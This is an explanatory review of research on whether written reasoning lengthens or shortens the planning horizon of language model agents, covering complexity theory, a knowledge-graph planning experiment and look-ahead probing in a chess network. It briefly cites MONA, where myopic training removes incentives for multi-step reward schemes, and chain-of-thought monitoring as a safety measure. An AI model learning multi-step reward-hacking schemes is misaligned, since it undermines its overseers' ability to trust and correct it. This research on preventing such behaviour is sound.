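# Does explicit deliberation make language model agents more myopic or more far-sighted?

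## What deliberation, myopia and planning horizon mean for a language model agent

A language model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command, clicking a link or moving a piece in a game. It observes the result of each action before choosing the next. Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, sometimes in a line and sometimes over many pages. Researchers disagree about whether this helps the agent consider more distant consequences or ties it more closely to whatever looks best right now. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but a good part of it arises because "horizon" and "myopia" each have several meanings in this literature, and a finding about one meaning is easy to mistake for a finding about another.

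### Tokens, hidden states and written reasoning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each run, called a forward pass, yields one token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are neural networks with a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state or activation, for every token in the text. It does this using the layer below's hidden states for that token and the earlier ones. The model computes the next token's probabilities from the top layer's hidden states.

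*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) points out that a language model does a fixed amount of processing per token. The token after "2 + 2 =" passes through as many layers as the token that names a move in a hard chess position. Information also travels only upward through the layers. If the model works something out in layer 40, layer 5 cannot use it in any later forward pass unless the model writes it down as a token, which enters at the bottom layer the next time the model runs. For this reason, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper on reading models' reasoning as a safety measure, treats the text as a form of working memory.

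"Explicit deliberation" in a language model agent means written reasoning, or chain of thought, which is text that the model produces before its answer or action and uses as working space. The full text for one decision is called a reasoning trace. At first, models wrote such text mainly when a prompt asked for it or showed examples of it. Developers now train reasoning models to write it before answering, and some of these models have a thinking mode that the user can switch on or off, which is convenient for experiments.

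The usual way to combine reasoning and action comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). At each step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action based on its context, which holds all the observations and actions so far. *ReAct* added another kind of action, the thought, which can be any text. A thought lengthens the context that the model's later forward passes take as input, but it doesn't change the environment or bring back an observation. The paper compares this to a cook who remarks, between two steps, that everything is now cut and the water should go on, or that soy sauce will have to replace the missing salt. Thoughts may come before every action or only where the model happens to produce one.

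For example, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent built on GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small reasoning model from OpenAI. The model gets a text picture of a square grid with walls and a goal, reasons in writing, and outputs a single move (up, down, left or right). It then gets the new picture and repeats the process. Reaching the goal may take twenty moves, and the model may write hundreds of tokens before each one.

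Studies of planning differ in whether they count steps as tokens or as moves. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) examines how far a model plans over future tokens before it settles on the next one. A grid-world experiment can examine the same thing for future moves. The results may differ, because a model can have the end of its sentence well planned without having planned the move after next.

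### Four meanings of a short horizon

Suppose an agent has to choose between two actions. Action A gives a reward of 3 now and nothing later. Action B gives nothing now and a reward of 10 at the next step, provided the agent carries out that step. If both steps count equally and nothing goes wrong, B is better, with a total reward of 10 compared with 3 for A. An agent may still choose A, for reasons that are largely unrelated to one another.

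It may not look far enough. Lookahead depth is the number of future steps that influence the present choice. Counting the immediate payoff as the first step, an agent that looks one step ahead compares 3 with 0 and takes A, while an agent that looks two steps ahead compares 3 with 10 and takes B. (In two-player games the unit is the ply, a single move by one player.) A rule that always picks the action with the best immediate score is a step-wise greedy policy. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, write it as

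π(s) = argmax over a of r̂(s, a, T(s, a)),

where s is the present state, a is an available action, T(s, a) is the state that the action leads to, and r̂ is the score for making that one transition. Nothing beyond T(s, a) appears in the formula, so no payoff at the second step, however large, can change the choice.

An agent can also see both steps but care less about the later one. Time preference is how much less an agent values an outcome because it comes later. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) defines the subjective value of an option as its reward multiplied by a weight that depends on the delay. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, normally uses the weight γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 and t is the number of steps to wait. B is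 then worth 10γ, and the agent takes A whenever γ is below 0.3. Even a mild discount compounds, so at γ = 0.9 a reward fifty steps away keeps only about half a percent of its value. For this reason, *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) describes the discount factor as setting an effective horizon for the agent.

A single discount factor does not describe every kind of impatience. Psychologists and economists often model people with a hyperbolic weight, 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and then flattens. With k = 4, B is worth 10/5 = 2, so the agent takes A. If both rewards are delayed by one more step, A is worth 3/5 = 0.6 and B is worth 10/9, or about 1.1, so the same agent prefers B. An agent with γ = 0.2 would take A in both cases, because an extra step of delay scales both options by the same factor. One choice between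 a sooner and a later reward is therefore weak evidence of an agent's general time preference.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues use "time horizon" for the moment when somebody evaluates the outcome, and distinguish it from preference. If the user will judge the result after the first step, A is the correct choice however patient the agent is.

Execution length is a separate quantity, the number of steps an agent can carry out before it fails. If the agent completes the second step with probability q, the expected payoff of B is 10q, so the agent does better with A when q is below 0.3. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separate planning, which is deciding what steps to take and in what order, from execution, which is carrying them out. Their test removes the need to plan. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers,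 then one or more of those words at each turn, and has to keep a running total of their values. It can fail only by looking up or adding a number incorrectly.

The arithmetic of execution is simple if each step succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, and the agent never repairs a mistake. The chance of getting through t steps is then p^t. The number of steps at which the success rate falls to s is

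H = ln(s) / ln(p), rounded up.

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has an even chance (s = 0.5) of completing 69 steps without an error, and one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing 693. Sinha and colleagues offer the formula as an illustration, since a real model's step accuracy can drift during a run and the model can correct its own mistakes. Still, the formula shows how an agent could get much better at long tasks without looking any further ahead.

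Low execution length and strong discounting can produce the same behaviour because, as Fedus and colleagues explain, a discount factor can also be interpreted as the probability at each step that the episode continues. An agent with a discount factor of 0.2 and an agent that completes 20% of its second steps both value B at 2. A record of their choices would not tell them apart, but changing the situation does. The table assumes that the unreliable agent knows its own failure rate.

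| Why the agent takes A | Its choice if B's later payoff rises to 100 | Its choice if the second step becomes certain to succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It looks only one step ahead | A | A |
| It discounts by a factor of 0.2 | B | A |
| It completes 20% of second steps | B | B |

An unreliable agent that does not know its failure rate chooses B in the original problem and usually ends up with nothing. If a benchmark records only final scores, that agent looks like one that cannot plan, even though its planning was fine.

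Training myopia describes how a model was trained, and a model trained this way may or may not choose myopically. Training is myopic when the model receives no reward for effects beyond the current step, or beyond the current episode (one complete attempt at a task). Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards that follow. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines myopic optimisation as counting only the immediate reward, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0 or the horizon to one step. *MONA* studies this for safety, because such training removes the incentive to learn schemes that take several steps to produce reward.

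If the only reward in training is the payoff at each step, myopic training teaches the agent to choose A. But the trainer can add to the reward an overseer's estimate of how useful an action will turn out to be, which Farquhar and colleagues call non-myopic approval. If the overseer gives B an approval of 8, training favours B by 8 to 3, even though no reward from the second step is passed back to the first. Far-sighted behaviour can also appear without this approval. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of language models that learn by predicting the next token and still write coherent paragraphs. A training horizon of one therefore doesn't imply a lookahead depth of one.

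Next-token prediction is in one respect not myopic, despite its name. Training adjusts a language model's weights to reduce its prediction errors, and Wu and colleagues observe that errors at later tokens also adjust the computation at earlier tokens. Training therefore favors hidden states that will be useful later in the sequence. Wu and colleagues reserve the word "myopic" for a special training scheme that prevents later errors from adjusting earlier computation, so a standard language model is not myopic in their sense.

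### What writing might do to lookahead

The transformer architecture gives a reason to expect deliberation to lengthen the planning horizon. A fixed number of layers can perform only so many serial computations in one forward pass, and working out the consequences of an action's consequences takes serial computation. Writing lifts this limit because every later forward pass can use what the model has already written, such as that B gives nothing now and 10 later. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues that when a task needs a long enough chain of serial steps, a transformer has to pass part of the chain through its text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) puts bounds on how much serial computation a network can do without writing. It also warns that the argument depends on the architecture, because a recurrent network, which feeds its own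 activations back into itself, could run long computations without writing them out.

If writing out their reasoning lets agents simulate the future, turning reasoning on should move their choices from A to B. The gain should be large when the payoff is many steps away and small when a single forward pass already finds the answer. Deleting or altering the simulated future in the trace should change the action. Hidden states late in the trace should also contain more information about later moves than hidden states at the start.

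However, this argument is only about what a model has the capacity to do. A model with room to simulate the future may use it for something else, such as working out where the walls are or restating the rules of the game.

Wang and colleagues expect the opposite effect. They argue that a model reasoning step by step favors whichever continuation is most plausible at that point. Because plausibility is a local score, the reasoning amounts to a step-wise greedy policy, for which they also prove worst-case results. They call an action a "myopic trap" if it scores well locally but leads to a poor outcome, as action A does. A bad first action can also put the good outcomes out of reach, because each later step starts from where the earlier ones left the agent. They propose that the agent simulate what follows each action, use the value of those outcomes to make the present choice, and commit only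 to the next action before planning again. In the example, the agent would simulate both branches, count the 10 that follows B toward B's value, take B, and then plan again.

On this view, more reasoning should leave the agent at A, perhaps more firmly than before, and the agent should fall further short of a true planner as the task requires more steps. The commitment point, after which the model's preferred action no longer changes, should come early in the trace, and the rest of the text should elaborate on that choice. Hidden states late in the trace should contain a lot of information about the next action and less about the ones after it.

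The definition is weak because Wang and colleagues assume from the outset that reasoning is greedy. An agent that compares two futures in its trace and acts on the comparison is not greedy in their sense. Only experiments can settle whether real traces contain such comparisons and whether the agent's action depends on them. The answer may also vary by task. A model could well use its written reasoning to search four moves deep in a puzzle and still commit too early in a hundred-step task.

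### Finding information and showing that the model uses it

Several of these predictions concern hidden states, which are long lists of numbers. The standard tool for interpreting them is a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from another network's hidden states. In the example, one could collect hidden states from just before the agent acts, in many versions of the problem, and train a probe to tell whether B's later payoff was 10 or 0. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the hidden states contain information about that payoff.

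A probe may accurately predict information from an agent's hidden states even if the agent doesn't use that information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this to researchers training the probe separately, after the original network is finished. The probe's accuracy therefore reflects what the hidden states contain, regardless of how the network makes its decision. The network may retain much of its input without acting on it, and a powerful probe may even learn the answers by itself. One check Belinkov describes is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels, where a high score shows that the probe is memorising.

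Showing that the agent uses information in its hidden state requires a causal intervention, in which the experimenter changes that state and observes whether behaviour changes. For example, the experimenter runs the agent on the version in which B later pays 10, but overwrites the relevant hidden state with the one from the version in which B pays 0. If the agent now switches from B to A, the information about the later payoff was helping to determine its choice. If nothing changes, the agent may not have used the information, or the network may hold a second copy that the intervention missed. Experimenters can test written reasoning in the same way, by editing a sentence of the trace and letting the model continue from there.

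Latent planning means that a model internally represents a later output, and that this representation both causes the output and shapes what comes before it. Neither a successful probe nor a single changed output is enough to show this. If the agent in the example plans latently, altering its representation of the second step would change both what it does at that step and the action it takes now to get there.

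## Theory: what written steps make possible and when step-by-step choice fails

Theorists have proved results that seem to support both sides. A transformer that writes down intermediate steps can solve problems that it cannot solve in a single forward pass, including some that require looking ahead. But an agent that picks each action by a local score can do arbitrarily worse than one that plans. These results are compatible because the first is about how much computation a reasoning trace allows, while the second is about one particular rule for choosing actions. It is still an open question whether real agents that write reasoning traces in effect choose actions by that rule.

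### What written steps add

To predict where a sequence of actions leads, an agent often has to apply the rules of its environment repeatedly, each time starting from the previous result. A person does the same when tracking one of five cups through a list of shuffles. Some problems of this kind have a shortcut. On an open grid, the final position depends only on how many moves go in each direction, and a machine can count those all at once. Most complexity theorists believe that no such shortcut exists for arbitrary shuffles of five cups.

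Theorists make this precise with circuits, which are networks of logic gates. A circuit's depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. The class AC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. TC0 adds gates that take a majority vote, and NC1 lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input length. Because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, a single pass resembles a circuit of constant depth. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a transformer that stores each number in a fixed number of bits can solve only problems in AC0 if it answers without writing intermediate steps. Such a transformer can't even tell whether a long string of bits has an even number of ones. If the number of bits used to store each number can grow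 with the logarithm of the input length, the limit rises to TC0.

Writing intermediate steps removes the limit. Li and colleagues showed that a transformer of constant depth can simulate a circuit of any depth by writing one token for each gate. The position encoding, which marks where a token stands in the text, identifies the next gate and where its inputs are. Attention, which moves information between tokens, fetches the input values. A further layer computes the gate's output, and the model writes it as a token for later forward passes to use.

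Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, did the same for Turing machines, the standard abstract model of a computer. If CoT(t) stands for the problems that some transformer solves with t(n) written steps on inputs of length n, their main result is

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n).

With t written steps, a transformer can do anything a Turing machine does in t steps, but nothing beyond what a Turing machine can do with about t cells of memory. The construction behind the first result needs a slightly idealised transformer, with more flexible normalisation than usual and attention spread evenly over the best matches.

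| Written steps for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve | What this means for looking ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Counting moves on an open grid |
| About log n | At most L, the problems that need only logarithmic memory | No known problem that it adds |
| About n | Every process with a fixed number of states, and more | Following a given sequence of actions to its end |
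| About n² | Also whether one node of a directed graph can reach another | Finding out whether any route leads to the goal |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time | Any search that takes polynomial time |

The graph problem is close to planning, with states as nodes and actions as links. But the input has to list the whole graph, and few agents get such a list. With four possible moves at each step, there are more than a million sequences of ten moves. A trace can follow one sequence to the end with little compute but can't follow them all, so the agent still has to decide which ones to write out.

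The second row of the table matters for agents that write only a line before acting. Li and colleagues explain that so few tokens add little because a circuit can try every possible short trace in parallel and keep the consistent one. There are 2^T traces of T binary tokens, which is only polynomial in n when T is about log n.

They also trained small transformers to compose shuffles of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy stayed near 20%, the level of random guessing, in most of the settings they tried. Written steps also give a model more answers to learn from in training, so the researchers trained other models with the same intermediate results as labels, but didn't let them write the results down and read them back. Those models still failed, and only the models that wrote their steps solved the task well. On addition modulo 7, which has a parallel shortcut, shallow models trained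 with the extra labels handled moderately long inputs.

In these experiments the researchers designed the chains of steps by hand and trained the models to reproduce them. An ordinary language model has to find useful steps by itself, and Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their constructions do not show that it can learn to do so. The theorems also concern inputs of unlimited length, so they do not establish how many moves ahead a network with, say, sixty layers can look in one pass.

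### Whether the complexity assumptions still hold

The gain from writing is certain for transformers of fixed precision, because mathematicians have proved that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity. The other separations depend on unproved assumptions. The claim that a transformer with logarithmic precision needs writing to track the cups depends on the assumption that TC0 is smaller than NC1. The claim that log n steps are too few for graph search depends on the assumption that L is smaller than NL, its nondeterministic counterpart.

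AI systems settled several famous questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but apparently not whether TC0 equals NC1 or whether L equals NL. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* that the Exponential Time Hypothesis had been refuted, but the theorems do not use that hypothesis. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) has forty groups of results in theoretical computer science, and none has a title that indicates an answer on TC0 and NC1. One group proves that randomness adds no power to logarithmic memory, but this does not decide whether L equals NL. Anthropic proved in November that VP ≠ VNP, as described in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), but that result concerns circuits that add and multiply polynomials and does not carry over to these Boolean classes.

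Merrill and Sabharwal show that linearly many steps cannot handle every context-free language (the kind of grammar that describes nested brackets) unless a computer can parse such languages in roughly quadratic time. The best parsing method they cite is as fast as matrix multiplication, whose exponent is now known to be exactly 9/4, as Aaronson (2026) relates in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. That method therefore cannot reach quadratic time, which makes it slightly more plausible that no method can, although a different one still might.

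### The case that step-by-step choice is short-sighted

However, a model may not use the capacity that written steps give it. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, calls token-by-token generation "inherently myopic" and looks to search methods that explore alternative thoughts and backtrack. Wang and colleagues try to prove that step-by-step reasoning must fail at long tasks. Their proofs replace the reasoning with a score û(s, a) for action a in state s, and do not assume that this score reflects later rewards.

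Suppose the score ranks a left door above a right door. Their Proposition 3.1 uses an environment in which neither door gives an immediate reward. The left door leads to an empty room, and the right door leads to a room that gives a reward of M at the next step. The greedy agent picks the left door and gets 0, while the best agent gets M. The gap can be arbitrarily large because M can be any number.

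Keeping more partial plans does not help in the worst case. Beam search keeps the B partial plans with the highest total scores. For Proposition 3.2, Wang and colleagues add more bad doors. If B is 8, nine bad doors with a score of 1 fill all eight places, and beam search drops the good door, which has a score of 0, before reaching its payoff.

Proposition 3.3 uses the two doors again, but now the agent simulates each door and the room behind it. It finds M by adding up the rewards. Wang and colleagues call this one-step lookahead, but its lookahead depth is two because it adds up two rewards.

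Deeper lookahead has a worst case too, which they prove in an appendix. If an agent adds up k rewards, an adversary can place every payoff just beyond the k-th. Over an episode of H steps the agent then loses at least

R_max · ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋,

where R_max is the largest single reward and the brackets mean rounding down. An agent that looks three rewards ahead in a 13-step episode can miss three full payoffs. So the propositions do not single out reasoning as the one method that can fail. Any planner with limited lookahead can fail in an environment built against it, though a deeper one fails less often.

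### The knowledge-graph experiment

Wang and colleagues tested whether such failures occur in practice, using questions that an agent answers by moving through a knowledge graph, a database in which links such as "directed by" connect people, places and things. To find where a film's director was born, the agent moves from the film to the director and then to the birthplace. The main diagnosis used WebQSP, where most questions need one or two moves, and CWQ, where they typically need two to four. The agent always received a part of the graph that contained a path to the answer, so missing data could not explain a failure. The default model was LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta.

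The experiment kept the model and the agent program fixed and changed only the rule for choosing moves. The single-step rule took the move with the best immediate score. Beam search kept eight partial paths. The lookahead rule simulated two moves for each option, choosing the second greedily.

The fourth rule, FLARE, implements their proposal to simulate outcomes and replan after every action. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from game-playing programs. At each decision, the language model proposes up to eight moves. FLARE then runs sixteen simulations, each up to three moves deep, and steers them toward the move with the highest value of

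Q(s, a) + c · √(log N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1)).

Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, N is the number of visits, and c is 1.4. The first term favours moves with good results so far, and the second favours moves that FLARE has rarely tried. The language model compares whole simulated paths, and FLARE credits each path's result to all the moves along it.

Each table cell gives CWQ first and WebQSP second. In these graphs, a myopic trap leads away from the answer or onto a much longer route. The accuracy figures are for LLaMA 3.1 8B in the agent program Think-on-Graph.

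| Rule | First move is a trap | Average step of first error | Recovery after first error | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single step | 56.3% / 51.8% | 1.6 / 1.8 | 5.2% / 6.1% | 46.9% / 73.8% |
| Beam search | 72.4% / 69.9% | 2.0 / 2.2 | 11.1% / 12.9% | 51.3% / 77.1% |
| Lookahead | 24.7% / 18.9% | 2.8 / 2.9 | 21.4% / 26.4% | 52.7% / 77.9% |
| FLARE | 17.8% / 14.6% | 3.4 / 3.2 | 29.6% / 31.7% | 58.1% / 85.6% |

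The small model with FLARE roughly matched the much larger GPT-4o with the single-step rule on CWQ (58.2%) and beat it on WebQSP (78.3%). Wang and colleagues also forced the first move. The rules performed equally well after a correct one, and all of them failed after a trap. This is good evidence that the first move decided the outcome in these tasks.

The trap rates are weaker evidence than they look. A move counts as a trap only if it ranks near the top on the immediate score, and the single-step rule picks whatever ranks at the top, so its high trap rate partly follows from the definition. The trap rates and the accuracy figures also cannot cover the same questions. If 51.8% of single-step runs on WebQSP began with a trap and only 6.1% of runs recovered from an error, at most about 51% could have succeeded, yet the reported accuracy is 73.8%. The trap measurements probably cover only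 questions with a suitable trap. The accuracy gain has neither problem. Beam search falls into more traps than the single-step rule but still answers more questions correctly.

### Whether a reasoning trace is a step score

The single-step rule in this experiment scores the available moves and takes the highest-scoring one, without a long written trace in which the model could try a move, find that it leads nowhere and go back. The experiment therefore shows that a language model chooses better moves when a program makes it examine their consequences, but it does not compare a model that reasons freely with one that answers immediately.

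The proofs have the same gap. Taking the highest-scoring action is short-sighted only if the score ignores later rewards. In reinforcement learning theory, an agent that knows the total future reward each action leads to, assuming it acts well afterwards, can act optimally by taking the highest-scoring action at every step. If a model works out in its trace that one door leads to an empty room and the other to M, its preference at the end of the trace can reflect that difference, even though it picks every token by its immediate probability. The construction behind Proposition 3.1 rules this out because it fixes the preference before choosing the environment. Experiments with four-in-a-row traces can test whether the model's preference comes to reflect what it worked out in the trace.

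The expressivity theorems also count against reading the propositions as a limit on written reasoning in general. FLARE does a bounded amount of work per decision, so a transformer with enough written steps could in principle carry out the same search in its own trace. It would have to learn to do so, and one result in the same paper suggests that training can achieve something comparable. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation where the agent has to find and use objects, Wang and colleagues report a 61.3% success rate for a ReAct agent and 77.8% for the same agent with FLARE. A policy trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without external search, a difference from FLARE of less than one task in the 200 sampled. In their table, Wang and colleagues also describe the trained policy as having partial lookahead, which is hard to reconcile with the claim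 that reasoning is greedy whether it comes from prompting or from reinforcement learning.

### A task where next-token training fails to teach foresight

A model's scores might lack information about the future because of how it learned them. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) isolates this possibility with a small task. The task uses a star graph, which has a central node with several arms, each a chain of nodes. The model reads the graph's links in shuffled order, along with the central node and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write the path from the centre to the goal. Only the first move is difficult, because it requires knowing which arm ends at the goal. After that, every node has only one way onward.

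Next-token training normally shows the model the correct answer so far and asks for the next token, a practice called teacher forcing. In this task, once the input includes the first node of the correct arm, the model can predict each later node by looking up the one link that leads out of the current node. Models quickly learn this trick, which needs no foresight, and almost all of the training signal goes into it. Only the error on the first node still trains the model to search, and in these experiments that was not enough. At test time the models picked an arm at random, so they solved about half of the graphs with two arms and a fifth of those with five. Bachmann and Nagarajan found this in transformers and in Mamba, a recurrent architecture, even on new graphs of the same size as those in training.

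The proofs behind the greedy argument assume a learned score that carries no information about where a choice leads, and this result is an actual example of one. But the failure went away when the researchers changed the training. Models that had to write the path backwards from the goal learned the task, because each node on the way back has only one predecessor. In some settings, models also learned it when the earlier part of the answer was hidden during training, so that they had to predict the whole path at once.

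Later work narrowed the claim further. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, proved that a transformer can express a solution to the task and found settings in which models learn it even with teacher forcing. It helped, for example, to show a model the same graph several times with different goals. Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *The Belief State Transformer*, solved the task with a network that learns to predict both forward from the beginning of a text and backward from its end.

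The backward path is also a simple example of deliberation that extends lookahead, because a model that first writes the route from goal to centre can read the right first move from it. Reinforcement learning on the final result, which developers use for many reasoning models, also avoids the leak. During this training the model continues from its own first move, so it gets no reward for following the wrong arm, however accurately it does so.

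### When a short horizon is the better choice

The lookahead in both the propositions and the knowledge-graph experiment uses the environment's true rules. A model that simulates the future in its reasoning trace has to predict what each action will do instead. Its prediction errors compound, as execution errors do. If the errors are independent, a model that predicts 90% of steps correctly has about a 35% chance of predicting ten in a row correctly.

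Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that an agent in this position can do better by planning over a shorter horizon than the one it actually cares about. Let γ_eval be the discount factor by which somebody judges the agent and γ the smaller one that it plans with. Their upper bound on the loss is a sum of two terms. One is the price of ignoring the distant future,

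R_max · (γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)),

and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The other comes from errors in the agent's model of the world. It shrinks as the agent gathers more data but grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − γ)², so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by a hundred or more. With little data, the lowest total often lies at a γ well below γ_eval.

They explain this as a form of overfitting. If the agent knows the immediate rewards and plans with γ = 0, its beliefs about what happens next don't affect its choices, so it can arrive at only one policy, except for ties. As γ rises, different beliefs lead to different policies, and the agent can settle on one that looks excellent only because of a mistake in its model.

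An agent that predicts poorly may be right to give distant consequences little weight, so a short lookahead depth is not by itself a sign of bad reasoning. Replanning after every action limits the effect of prediction errors, because the agent replaces its predicted state with the real one. In ALFWorld, FLARE, which replans, succeeded in 77.8% of tasks, compared with 73.5% for tree search that committed to a whole plan, although the two methods may differ in other ways. Experimenters could test whether short lookahead comes from poor predictions or from a step-wise greedy policy by giving the agent an accurate simulator. An agent limited by poor predictions should then start to act on later consequences, while a greedy one should choose as before.

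## Look-ahead inside networks that play chess and solve puzzles

The theorems do not establish how far ahead a particular network can look in one forward pass. Researchers have studied this in networks that play chess or solve puzzles without writing any reasoning. The rules are fixed and the best continuation is often known, so researchers can check whether the network represents a future move and whether that representation affects its current move.

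### Strong play without search

Chess programs usually search by playing out many continuations and comparing the results. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers to play without search. They took positions from ten million human games and had Stockfish 16, a leading search-based program, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict those estimates. To choose a move, a program runs the network once for every legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

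This network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the chess site Lichess. Its rating against other programs was only 2299, though the two pools of players are hard to compare. It also found the whole winning sequence in 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, and only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training data.

None of this proves that the network looks ahead. Stockfish produced its estimates by searching, so they contain information about the future, and a network that has learned what a winning position looks like can play well without working out any continuation. Ruoss and colleagues attribute the puzzle results to good value estimates that the program uses greedily. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) also describes the work as distilling a search algorithm into a transformer.

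One weakness of the network fits this explanation. In an overwhelmingly won position, the network predicts a winning chance close to 100% for many moves, so it cannot distinguish a checkmate in three from a checkmate in five. It also has no record of its earlier moves, and it sometimes switches between winning plans until the position is no longer won.

Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters constant. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers and 81.3% with sixteen, with no further gain at thirty-two. More layers allow more serial computation, but we can't tell from playing strength alone whether a network uses it to look ahead or to evaluate the current position more precisely.

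### A future move inside Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the hidden states of the policy network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that combines a neural network with tree search. They removed the search and kept only the policy network, which takes one position as input and gives a probability for every legal move in a single forward pass. The network has 15 layers and treats each square of the board as a token, so it has a separate hidden state for each square at each layer.

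In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6 (ply 1), a black pawn captures it (ply 2), and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4 (ply 3). The knight move only makes sense because of the rook move, so if Leela looks ahead, its hidden states should contain information about ply 3 that affects its choice of ply 1.

The researchers started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept those that probably require look-ahead. They discarded a puzzle if a much smaller network gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's correct moves, since simple patterns might be enough to solve it. Leela had to give each of the player's correct moves at least 50% probability. The small network also had to give at least 50% to the opponent's reply, so that there was a single clear line of play. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

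The restriction to a single best line is necessary because if Black had two good replies, White's next move would depend on which one Black chose, and there would be no single correct ply 3 to look for. But the restriction also makes the positions unusual, so the results can't be used to estimate how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game. The filters also favoured sacrifices. The reply captures the piece that has just moved in 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, and most of the effects are weaker in the other 17%.

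The main experiment uses activation patching, a causal intervention that copies a hidden state from one run of a network into another:

1. Run Leela on the puzzle and record the probability of the correct move.
2. Make a small change to the position, such as removing a pawn, so that this move no longer works. The researchers picked changes that had a large effect on Leela and little effect on the small network.
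3. Run Leela on the changed position and save its hidden states.
4. Run Leela on the original puzzle again, but overwrite the hidden state of one square at one layer with the saved one.

If the probability of the correct move falls, that hidden state held information Leela needed. Jenner and colleagues measured the fall in the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is that move's probability.

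In the example, the square that matters most changes from layer to layer. In early layers it is the square where the researchers altered the position. In middle layers it is h4, where the rook will land two plies later, and in late layers it is g6, where the knight lands. Across all puzzles, overwriting the landing square of ply 3 at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the 61 unrelated squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

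Information about ply 3 has to reach the square from which Leela reads ply 1. Each layer has 24 attention heads that can carry it there, and one in layer 12, labelled L12H12, often does. This head has 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting to zero the single weight that links the landing squares of plies 3 and 1 lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

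Other heads carry information between squares along the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. A rook head, for example, can carry information from h4 to the squares that a rook on h4 would attack. Jenner and colleagues blocked the information leaving the landing square of ply 3, but only in the heads for the type of piece that would move there. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. Blocking the heads for other types of piece had little effect. The effect therefore depends on what the piece could do after arriving, which is hard to explain if Leela only represents the square as important.

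They also trained a probe to find ply 3. It gives each square y the score

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_1),

where h_y is the hidden state of square y, h_1 is the hidden state of the landing square of ply 1, and U and V are matrices learned in training. The highest-scoring square is the predicted landing square of ply 3. A second probe of the same form then finds the square the piece comes from. Accuracy for the landing square peaked at 92% after layer 12, while the same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. The probe did not have to work out the move by itself, then, and the patching results indicate that Leela uses the information.

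### Longer lines and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied these methods to plies 5 and 7. In most types of puzzle, overwriting the landing square of ply 5 made the correct first move less likely. For ply 7 the effect was small, and a probe did only slightly better than it did on a random network. Seven plies, which cover the player's present move and next three, seem to be close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

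Search involves comparing several lines, not just following one. To test whether Leela does this, Cruz found about 600 puzzles in which it was split between two first moves, giving each a probability of at least 30%. Overwriting the landing square of ply 3 in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, as one would expect if Leela's choice depends on where both lines lead. However, the groups of puzzles in this analysis were small (36 to 111 each), and Cruz does not rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

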